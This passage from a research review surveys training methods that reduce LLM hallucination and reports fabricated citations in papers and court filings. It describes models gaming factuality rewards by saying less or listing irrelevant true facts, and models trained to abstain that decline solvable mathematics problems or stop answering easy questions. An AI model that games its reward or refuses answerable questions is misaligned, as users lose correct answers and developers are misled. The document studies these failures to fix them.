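The model learned the known examples faster than the unknown ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point, but they reduced it later, as the model memorised them. When trained on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best before this training if stopped at the peak, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

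Across all the training sets, a straight line described test accuracy well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. In a set that is half known and half unknown, learning all the known examples adds 3.7 points and learning all the unknown ones subtracts 4.2.

Developers can avoid most of the harm by stopping early or removing the unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know". The model was then right on 61.8% of the questions it attempted, both at the peak and after 50 passes.

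*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, where accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 points. The 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues had suggested that the model learns to answer even when it lacks the knowledge. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of 10,000 made-up places. City-like names such as "Bergadena" lowered accuracy on real places by 10.3 points, while random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" lowered it by 2.1. If the model had only learned a habit of answering, both kinds of name should have done equal harm. They concluded that new facts interfere with old ones about similar names, so that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" can make the model more likely to place Milan in Greece too. This experiment covered only places and countries, whereas the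 2024 study also found damage on kinds of question that were absent from the training set.

To reduce the loss on known facts, Kaplan and colleagues save a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalise later versions for drifting from the copy's token probabilities. This cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

### Rewarding precision alone

Training on a model's own answers largely avoids the problem, because it mostly shifts probability between statements the model can already generate. Reinforcement learning does this with new answers at every step. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to models that reason at length before answering, which often made unsupported claims. On six sets of questions, VeriScore found support for 45% of the claims made by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55%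 for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning.

During training, the model generates four answers to each question, and the method makes those with above-average rewards more probable. If the reward measures only precision, the model can raise it by saying less or by stating correct facts that don't address the question. When a model in an early experiment was asked who Leon Wildes was, it called him an immigration attorney, said that details were not readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

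Chen and colleagues therefore designed a reward with three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The second term rewards detail. W is 1 if a judging model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B. In the last column, 50% would mean no change in quality.

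| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

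Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone shortens answers, but it did not in this comparison. The "+ 1" may be one reason, since an empty answer scores 0 and a single correct claim scores only 0.5. The answers did become less relevant, and rewarding detail made this worse because the model added true but general statements. Adding the relevance term solved the problem. The paper's main model leaves out the detail term, so its gain of 23 points in precision comes from the precision and relevance terms.

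DPO on pairs reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time, even though Chen and colleagues had limited the length difference within each pair to 10%.

Before training with the reward, the model's answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there and gave a made-up number of emergency visits. After training, the answer kept the statement that the emergency department is one of the city's busiest but left out the number.

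No human readers checked these results, and VeriScore was used for both training and testing, though with different underlying models. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer, too long for a method that scores thousands of them. Chen and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searches during training by preparing checklists of facts in advance, which takes about 20 hours.

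### Checklists of what an answer should contain

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a simpler reward of 1 if the evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise. This all-or-nothing rule favors short answers more strongly. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 60% of the time and one with 50 claims only 8%. To counter this, the method penalizes the model for moving too far from its original probabilities, which helps preserve the correct answers it already gave.

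In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 only for answers with no unsupported sentences. Its answers became much shorter within a few training steps. They added a fixed penalty for very short answers, but the model still left out much of what the questions asked for.

Their main remedy is a rubric, a checklist of points that a good answer to the particular question should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft one, and a third model merges the drafts. Covering all the required points earns a coverage score of 0.8, and optional points can add up to 0.2 once the required ones are complete. The full reward is

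reward = 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × W

where G is 1 if no sentence is unsupported, C is the coverage score and W is again a win against the original model's answer.

If only support is rewarded, a correct one-sentence answer that covers one of five required points gets 1, the same as a complete and accurate answer. The combined reward gives the short answer 0.56 and the complete, accurate answer 1. It gives 0.5 to an answer that covers all five points but has one unsupported sentence, so the short answer still scores higher, but by far less than when only support is rewarded.

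The table gives the share of answers with no unsupported sentence, the coverage score and the number of factual sentences per answer. "Detail" and "relevance" are adapted from Chen and colleagues' reward.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: supported / coverage / sentences | DeepSeek 8B: supported / coverage / sentences |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21% / 0.46 / 16.0 | 21% / 0.36 / 19.4 |
| Support only | 41% / 0.33 / 11.7 | 51% / 0.16 / 8.6 |
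| Support, detail, relevance | 31% / 0.42 / 19.9 | 50% / 0.22 / 8.9 |
| Support, checklist, relevance | 27% / 0.50 / 24.9 | 38% / 0.46 / 17.8 |
| Checklist only | 10% / 0.55 / 36.0 | 15% / 0.53 / 34.5 |

The combined reward improved both support and coverage, but on Qwen it produced less than half the gain in support that rewarding support alone did. Rewarding support alone also lowered Qwen's win rate against a fixed rival in creative writing from 21% to 11%, while the combined reward raised it to 29%.

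### Scoring the steps of an argument

One score for a whole answer does not show where the reasoning went wrong. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, traced wrong answers by two small Qwen models to the first faulty step, then asked the same model about that step alone. The model answered correctly in nearly 70% of cases. One model listed the divisors of 220 correctly but added them to get 304 instead of 284. As this example suggests, many of the "facts" are mathematical steps rather than statements about the world.

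Their method generates eight responses to each question and has the model judge whether each reasoning step agrees with the other responses. Agreement with a response that reached the right answer counts four times as much as agreement with one that did not. In a response with the right answer, a step one standard deviation more consistent than that response's average gets 5% more credit, and no adjustment can exceed 20%. The adjustments roughly cancel out within each response and the final answer still decides the overall score, so the model gets no extra reward for cutting its reasoning down to a few safe steps.

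After training, errors on facts that the model knew in isolation fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning may account for part of the drop, because the comparison is with the model before this training. On three hallucination tests, the same Qwen model scored only about one to two points higher than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning, and training took about 40% longer.

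### Rewards with the source at hand

The largest drop in fabrication was on a narrower task. *KuaFu* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese internet company Tencent uses to answer questions about what its users have viewed and clicked. To save computing, the system condenses each item's text into a few short lists of numbers, and a language model answers from these. The model sometimes invented brands or events that were not in a user's history.

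In the last stage of training, a reward model compared each answer with the original, uncompressed text. It subtracted 0.45 for a fabrication, 0.24 for a wrong date, 0.24 for faulty reasoning and 0.07 for overlooking something in the history. A bonus for completeness kept the model being trained from scoring well by saying little.

On 1,000 test questions, the share of answers with a fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and the share of fully correct answers rose from 56% to 90%. The share of complete answers stayed at about 91%. The share that overlooked something rose by 1.5 points, as expected from the small penalty. Human raters found almost the same fall in fabrication as the automatic judge, 28.4 points against 29.0. But the test questions resembled the training questions, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because the user data are private.

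Claims are easier to score when the reward model has the complete source. It can read the whole history and identify any brand that does not appear there as unsupported. It can also tell what an answer has left out. Open questions are harder to score because no document lists every true statement, and a failed search does not prove a claim false.

The model's task is also easier, because most of the information is in its input and training only has to teach it to report that information correctly. On open questions, a reward can teach the model to leave out facts it never learned, but is unlikely to teach it those facts.

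When the prompt included a document, Wang and colleagues' combined reward raised the share of fully supported answers from 44% to 58% for Qwen and from 37% to 77% for DeepSeek. For biographies written from memory, the share fell from 10% to 0% for Qwen and rose from 0% to 10% for DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues attribute these low scores to the models' limited knowledge of the people.

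## Training models to say they do not know

A model that never learned a fact and has no source document can avoid a false answer only by abstaining. Training can encourage this because a network's activations already differ between familiar and unfamiliar names. However, most training and testing gives credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". Changing the reward reduces errors but also makes models decline some questions they could have answered.

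### How a model recognises a name

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer a question or decline it. The paper examines features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable idea. "Can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and they lead the model to decline. "Known name" features respond to familiar people and suppress the "can't answer" features. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name.

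To test this account, the researchers artificially switched on the "known name" features during the question about Batkin, and the model answered that he plays chess. The model can make a similar error without interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that other people wrote. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model could not recall a paper of his. The same mechanism may explain why models in HalluHard's side test did worse on obscure real things than on invented ones.

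Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate directions, to look for directions that were active almost only for known entities or almost only for unknown ones. The best directions separated known from unknown entities in all four categories. The "unknown" direction was active for the made-up player "Michael Joordan" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men".

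Adding the "unknown" direction to the activations made the two-billion-parameter chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction lowered refusals slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Because these additions were about twice the normal size of the activations, they do not show how much the directions matter in ordinary use. Removing the "unknown" direction from the network greatly reduced refusals, which is better evidence that it matters in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in the nine-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

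Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the base model, before its training as a chatbot, yet the same directions controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that training a model to abstain mostly connects an existing signal of unfamiliarity to the words "I don't know".

### Why guessing scores better

On a test that counts only right answers, a model with probability p of being right scores an average of p points per question by answering and none by abstaining. Even guessing a stranger's birthday at random gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing because developers tune them to do well on such tests.

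They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. Luo and colleagues derived the same kind of threshold for keeping or dropping a reasoning step. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain.

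*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) grades products that answer from documents and deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 80%. The test does not disclose the penalty to the products because it is meant to measure how they behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues, however, want the instructions to state the threshold. If it is hidden, the choice of penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher, and developers can dispute that choice.

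Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They want to change how the main benchmarks are scored because they think a few extra hallucination tests cannot outweigh hundreds of tests that reward guessing.

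The formula describes how a model should act if it knows p, its true chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, points out that a model can have the incentive without knowing p. A count of benchmarks also does not prove that leaderboards caused the guessing.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from the GPT-5 system card, the report published with the model. The last two columns add net scores for penalties of 1 and 3 points, which correspond to thresholds of 50% and 75%.

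| Model, on SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net, penalty 1 | Net, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini answered 51 more questions in every 100 than the newer model but got only two more right. It therefore has the higher accuracy score, despite making almost three times as many errors. More than half of the newer model's attempts were also wrong, so under either penalty that model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The comparison shows that accuracy alone can hide a large difference in error rates, but it doesn't show what caused that difference, because the models differ in more than how often they abstain.

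### From "I am unsure" to "I don't know"

In an early approach, *R-Tuning*, Hanning Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once. They added "I am sure" to the example if the answer matched the key and "I am unsure" if it did not, then fine-tuned the model on these examples. The fine-tuned model gives an answer and then states whether it is sure, so a program can withhold doubtful answers.

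The R-Tuning evaluation ranked answers by the model's confidence and scored how consistently the right ones came first, with 100 as a perfect score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, LLaMA-13B scored 69 with R-Tuning and 52 with ordinary fine-tuning. On exam subjects outside the training set, the scores were 77 and 67. But on unfamiliar topics in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-7B scored lower with R-Tuning (75) than without it (78).

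A single attempt is a rough test of knowledge, because a lucky guess is labeled "I am sure". The "unsure" examples also include the correct answer, so the model still trains on facts it does not know. Gekhman and colleagues found that this kind of training can increase errors.

Some later versions replace the answers the model does not know with "I don't know". Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared one such version with their own method. They sampled 256 answers to each question in CRAG, a set of factual questions, and changed the label to "I don't know" if none was right. Llama 3.1 8B learned from these labels to decline factual questions, but it also declined school mathematics problems that it could usually solve. It abstained on 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

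### Mathematics training and unanswerable questions

Many reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where only the right answer earns a reward. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how this affects refusals. They trained four small models on competition problems, then gave them unanswerable questions, and all four refused less often than before. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

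One problem describes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1. Someone erases a number, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. If the problem doesn't say that the list starts with 1, it has many solutions. Given that incomplete version, a model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Song and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to turn solvable problems into unanswerable ones, for instance by deleting a key fact. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these and told the model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The reward was 1 for solving a solvable problem or declining an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares ordinary training with the mixed training.

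| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines unanswerable word problems | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Declines unanswerable factual questions | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Solves school problems (GSM8K) | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| Solves competition problems (AMC 2023) | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model hardly learned to decline unanswerable problems until they made up 30% of its training set. After training on mathematics problems, the larger models also tended to decline unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the models reason about the limits of their knowledge. But the factual test contains only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100%.

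The reward teaches the model to notice faulty questions, but not to admit when it lacks an answer to a sound one. If a problem clearly has a solution but the model can't find it, declining earns nothing and a guess may earn a point. In a manual check, about 13% of the problems o3-mini had altered were not properly unanswerable. Any that were still solvable would have taught the models to decline without reason.

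### A reward with three values

TruthRL's rewards, as in the comparison with CalibraRL, are 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Training scores each response against the group of responses to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, both responses get −1, and the model learns nothing from them. If abstaining earns 0 instead, the average reward is −0.5, and the advantages are −1 for the wrong answer and +1 for "I don't know". When most responses in a group are right, the average is above 0, so abstaining becomes less likely. The same reward therefore encourages abstention on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones.

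The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Correct answers as examples | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Examples relabelled "I don't know" | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, two values | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, three values | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

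The last two rows directly test Kalai and colleagues' argument, because only the reward differs. When abstaining scored no better than an error, the model almost never abstained. With a three-valued reward, it made half as many errors and lost fewer than four points of accuracy. This training did not make it abstain too readily in general. On the school mathematics problems, it abstained only 2.7% of the time and was slightly more accurate than before training.

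Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. If abstaining earns a reward of a, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 is greater than a, which means the probability p of being correct must exceed (1 + a)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net, penalty 1 | Net, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
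| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 works best, but they measure the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so one error cancels one right answer. If an error cancels three right answers instead, the reward of 0.5 gives the best result.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tried to make abstention depend more strongly on how hard a question is. Their method starts from TruthRL's three values and adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention, where p̂ is the share of the group's attempted answers that are right.

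In a group of eight responses with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, TruthRL gives each abstention an advantage of 0.71. One of the six attempted answers is right, so p̂ is 1/6 and TIAR adds 0.67, for a total of 1.38. With five right answers and one wrong one, the advantage is −0.71, the adjustment is −0.67 and the total is −1.38. Pan and colleagues add the adjustment after computing the advantages because a higher reward for abstaining would raise the group average and weaken the signal from rare right answers. When they changed the reward instead, accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

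TIAR was tested on AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. The main score, F1, combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. TIAR scored higher than TruthRL on 17 of the 31 datasets, which is about what two equally good methods would produce by chance. It was more accurate on 11 of 24 datasets.

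According to the paper's abstract, TIAR has the best F1 in five of six categories, but in the detailed results for Llama, it leads in only one category and ties for first in another. For Qwen3-8B, it leads in two and ties for first in one. Each result comes from a single training run on 656 questions, and an adjustment of 0.3 times the usual size did worse than either no adjustment or the full one. This uneven pattern may be partly due to chance. TruthRL's advantages already depend on difficulty, as the example shows, so there may be little left for TIAR to improve.

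### How a penalty can silence a model

A larger penalty should make a model more selective, but it can stop the model from answering at all. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and declining earns 0, so a model should answer only when it is more than about 82% likely to be right. Suppose also that the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the other half. It earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 points for answering an easy question, and 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4 for answering a hard one. The model should therefore answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. But the same network handles both, so a change that makes it decline hard questions can also make it decline easy ones.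 Because the losses on hard questions are much larger than the gains on easy ones, the model becomes less likely to answer any question.

After that, it hardly recovers. If P is the probability of answering and m the average score for doing so, training changes the decision to answer in proportion to

P × (1 − P) × m

P × (1 − P) falls from 0.25 when P is 0.5 to about 0.001 when P is 0.001, at which point even a question worth answering has almost no effect. Developers usually also penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, but the effect of this penalty is multiplied by the same factor, so it shrinks too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero because a model that doesn't answer makes no mistakes, so a developer who watches only the reward will see an improvement.

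Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard quiz questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering 500 easy questions fell from nearly 1 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer them, the model was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. All three runs had the same result. In a single run with a seven-billion-parameter model, answering collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

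Comparing responses within a group adds a second distortion. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and the other one is wrong. With a penalty of 4.5, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. If it were right, its advantage would be +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore turns the penalty of 4.5 into a penalty of 1 and lowers the threshold from 82% to 50%.

TruthRL and TIAR use a penalty of 1, so this distortion does not affect them. Che and colleagues also suspect that a model answering every question in those studies would not have lost points on average. If so, their theory predicts no collapse. Llama did start with more right than wrong answers on CRAG when given retrieved documents.

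Their repair is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. A program withholds answers below the threshold only when people use the model. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The part after α × Y is highest on average when c equals the model's true chance of being right. Used alone, it can give a less accurate model a higher score. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 scores 1. With the α × Y term included and α = 2, the averages are 1.39 and 1, so the more accurate model scores higher. Che and colleagues show that α has to be greater than 1. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes nearly the same reward with α = 1, the borderline case.

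With α = 2, the small model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model answered 98% of questions, and its accuracy reached 94%. A simple classifier read the confidence from the network's internal values, so the experiment does not show that a model can state its confidence reliably in words. Che and colleagues also chose the training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, so their results do not show how often collapse happens in practice.

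### Right answers lost to caution

Every method that makes a model abstain more also loses some right answers. The table shows how many right answers each method loses and how many errors it avoids per 100 questions. The last column gives the break-even point, which is the number of right answers lost for each error avoided. Abstaining more is worthwhile if one error does more harm than that many right answers do good.

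| Change | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| From o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 2 | 49 | 0.04 |
| From two to three reward values, Llama, average of four question sets | 7.8 | 28.9 | 0.27 |
| From 0 to 0.5 for abstaining, Llama, CRAG | 6.1 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| From no training to "I don't know" labels, Llama, school mathematics | 80.6 | 9.9 | 8.1 |

A correct answer lost when a model abstains may have been only a lucky guess. In the second row, the model trained with two values answered about 37 more questions than the one trained with three and got about eight more right, or roughly one in five, so most of those questions were reasonable to decline. In the last row, however, the untrained model had solved 83% of the problems, and nearly all of the abstentions were unnecessary.

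Commercial models also differ in how they balance abstaining against answering. Pan and colleagues tested three of them on questions from FreshQA, including some that a model should decline because its information may be out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 73% of those, GPT-5.2 on 36% and Gemini 3 on 20%. On the questions with a reference answer, Gemini 3 got 82% right, GPT-5.2 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%. Judging by the percentages, the sample seems to have been only about 100 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

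No single balance between answering and abstaining suits every user. A student revising for a quiz may want an answer that is 60% likely to be right, while a pharmacist checking a dose would not. TruthRL fixes the confidence threshold for answering during training, so serving both would take two models. If a model instead outputs a well-calibrated confidence, a developer can set the threshold for each use without retraining the model.

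## Fabrications in everyday use

Benchmarks measure fabrication on questions that researchers chose. In everyday use, invented references are easier to track than other fabrications because a search can usually show whether a cited paper or court case exists. They also end up in journal articles and court filings, which stay on record.

### The Stanford retest

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation, though some other models still do. Turner (2026), in a commentary on the study titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the best models invent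 citations at a rate at or close to zero.

The citation test was one of 50 that the two Stanford researchers repeated. They picked widely cited findings about language models and ran each original experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend line to the results by release date. They then compared the size of the effect on that line at the end of September 2026 with the size in the original paper:

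relative effect = effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

A finding counts as expired if this ratio is 0.2 or less.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Inventing citations, miscounting letters, giving up a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing software packages, hallucinating in niche fields |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgment |
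| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praising whatever the user prefers |

An effect labelled "expired" can still occur. The finding about citations could have expired with 11% of citations still invented, a fifth of the original 55%. The label also describes the trend across the models, and Queen and Zou note that an expired effect can remain strong in some of them.

*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian report on the study, gives the average life of an effect as about 16 months. That average covers only the findings that expired, and about 60% of all known weaknesses were still visible two years after publication. A habit of reasoning too long about simple arithmetic disappeared fastest, after six weeks. Widely cited failures may fade faster than obscure ones, because developers hear about them and can train against them.

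Published error rates often describe models that have since been replaced. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), a survey of 1,864 studies that compare language models, found that the median model was 474 days old when the study appeared online. Of the 2026 publications, 69% tested models at least a year old, up from 16% in 2023. Turner mentions an April 2026 paper on student assessment with results from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

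### Medical and legal references

Other tests from the same period had much worse results. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates between 10.2% and 98.4%, depending on the model. For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabrications and 31.8% were correct in every detail checked. Most of the rest were presumably refusals or incorrect references to real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced as many traceable references as Claude Opus 4.6 but named the right authors less than half as often.

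These rates are harder to compare because some models decline to answer, as also happens on SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it answered only about half the time. Only two of the 26 models ever declined.

The two studies are compatible. Queen and Zou's clearest results are for newer models than Opus 4.8, and they found that hallucination in niche fields had decreased but not disappeared. Also, a model can cite the works it recalls most reliably when asked for a literature review, but not when asked about a narrow medical topic.

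Legal citations have not improved steadily either. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, researchers at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse than those early versions, with 6.57% of its citations false. The free version matters because many people who write their own court papers are unlikely to pay for a better one.

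Newer models in this test also cited more cases per document. If each citation has the same independent chance r of being false, the chance that a document with n citations contains at least one false one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 6.57% of citations are fabricated, a document with ten citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one fabrication, assuming the errors are independent. If a later model halves that rate but cites 20 cases per document, the chance is still 49%, and a judge has just as many faulty documents to deal with.

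### Invented references in published papers

Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers for works that do not exist. The papers came from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. The number of invented references rose sharply once researchers began to use language models widely, and a conservative estimate for 2025 is 146,932. These references were spread thinly over many papers, but were more common in fields that had taken up AI quickly, in papers whose wording suggested AI help, and among small teams and early-career authors.

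These patterns make language models the likely source, though the audit cannot show which model an author used or whether a particular paper involved one. People also make up references and copy each other's mistakes, but there is no obvious reason that a general decline in care would vary with AI adoption across fields.

Another group, led from Columbia University, found that the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers had risen more than twelvefold since 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Many of the fabricated references were in review articles, which doctors' organisations use when they write treatment guidelines. The rate rose while the best models improved. But it is a share of all published references, and in early 2023 people had found nearly all of those without a chatbot.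 As more authors take references from chatbots, the fabricated share can rise even if chatbots invent references less often.

Yin reports that preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of the invented references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports that arXiv now bans authors for a year if a paper shows clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. He also tested academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus and found that they almost never make up papers. These tools retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary program code rather than the language model. His test covered only 100 references, too few to distinguish a rate of zero from one of 2%, but earlier studies agree with his result. The remaining errors are wrong details copied from the index and real papers cited for claims they do not support.

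### Court filings

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim in New York against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had generated those too, and they contained more false citations. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

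Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, has kept *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court cases involving material invented by AI. A case normally qualifies only if a court has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on such material. The list therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the court wrote about them.

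| Date | Cases listed |
|---|---|
| About the end of May 2025 | 129 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first figure is from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, whose headline attributes all 129 to lawyers. Charlotin's list has always included people who represent themselves, and they now make up most of it, according to Nadia Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

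The total can only go up, so the number of new cases per quarter is more informative, and it has been falling. Amanda Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

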